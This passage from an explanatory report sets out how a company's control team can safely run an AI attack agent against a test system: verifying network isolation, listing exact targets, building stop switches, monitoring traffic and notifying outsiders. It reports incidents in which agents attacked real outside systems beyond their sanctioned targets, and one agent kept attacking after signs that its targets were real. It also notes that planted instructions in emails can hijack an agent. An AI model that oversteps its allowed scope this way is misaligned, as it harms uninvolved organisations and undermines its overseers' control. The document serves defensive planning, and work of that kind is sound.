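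These were deliberate attacks by specialists on free tools, so the results don't show how often criminals do this or how commercial products would fare. The results are strong evidence that a sandbox alone is not enough, because most of the tools that failed had one. The tools usually failed because their parts were poorly separated and had more access than they needed.

Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the tool as if the model were already hostile. The worker should get only the access its task requires, and the rest of the system should treat everything that comes from it as untrusted. They argue that this design also limits the damage when an agent makes a mistake without being attacked. It would have helped in the Irregular tests too, where the agents attacked real systems although nobody had manipulated them.

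This also concerns the invoice company, even though it owns the target. If it fills the test mailbox with copies of real supplier emails, one of them may contain a criminal's planted instructions, and the attack agent will read them.

### What the control team has to arrange

EU rules for banks let the control team suspend a test when something goes wrong. When the tester is an agent, this power is useful only if the team has prepared to use it. Suppose the finance director and the head of IT, who make up the invoice company's control team, want to run an attack agent against the test copy overnight.

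The team first has to verify the network limits, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular had done properly. A direct check takes minutes. The head of IT tries to open an outside website, the live payment system and the real mailbox from the attack agent's machine, and all three attempts should fail. Watching a few trial runs instead wouldn't be enough. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and at that rate a team that watched 100 runs would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one. The head of IT also makes sure the machine holds no passwords for anything outside the test, in case something in the target takes over the machine.

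The team then lists the permitted targets by exact address and tells the agent to leave everything else alone. A name isn't precise enough, as Irregular found when its invented company had the same name as a real website. Irregular normally checks such names when it creates a scenario, but now recommends checking them again before each run because new websites keep appearing. The invoice company has the same problem with the fictitious supplier in its register. The network should also enforce the list, since Mythos 5 kept attacking after fairly clear signs that its targets were real.

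Both the agent and the people on duty must also be able to stop the run. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the agent broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The harness should include a tool call that ends the exercise. The people on duty need a separate switch that cuts the machine's network connection, because a hostile target may have taken over the agent's software. Stopping the agent doesn't remove what it has left elsewhere. In one of the July cases, a harmful program stayed on a public site for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The stopping procedure should therefore include finding and removing anything the agent has published and any accounts it has opened.

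Somebody has to receive alerts while the test is running. The January incident went undetected for more than three months, and the April one for about three months, which Rep. Casar's office complained about in a letter to Anthropic. UK AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days into its test, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of noticing. Irregular warns that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what an attack agent does, because its job is to attack. Network traffic is a much clearer signal in a sealed test, because the agent has no legitimate reason to contact anything except the model and the listed targets. Any other connection attempt should end the run and immediately alert the head of IT.

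Finally, the control team needs a contact list for outsiders the test might affect. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. During such a delay, an organisation may keep using passwords that an agent has copied. Anthropic's published conditions for testers don't include notifying outsiders, so a company that adopts them should add this requirement. The invoice company's list would include its bank, its email provider, the supplier of the attack agent, and the national cybersecurity agency, which may be able to reach a victim the team hadn't anticipated. The team should also agree beforehand which parts of the trace it can share, so that the victim can find out what the agent read or changed.
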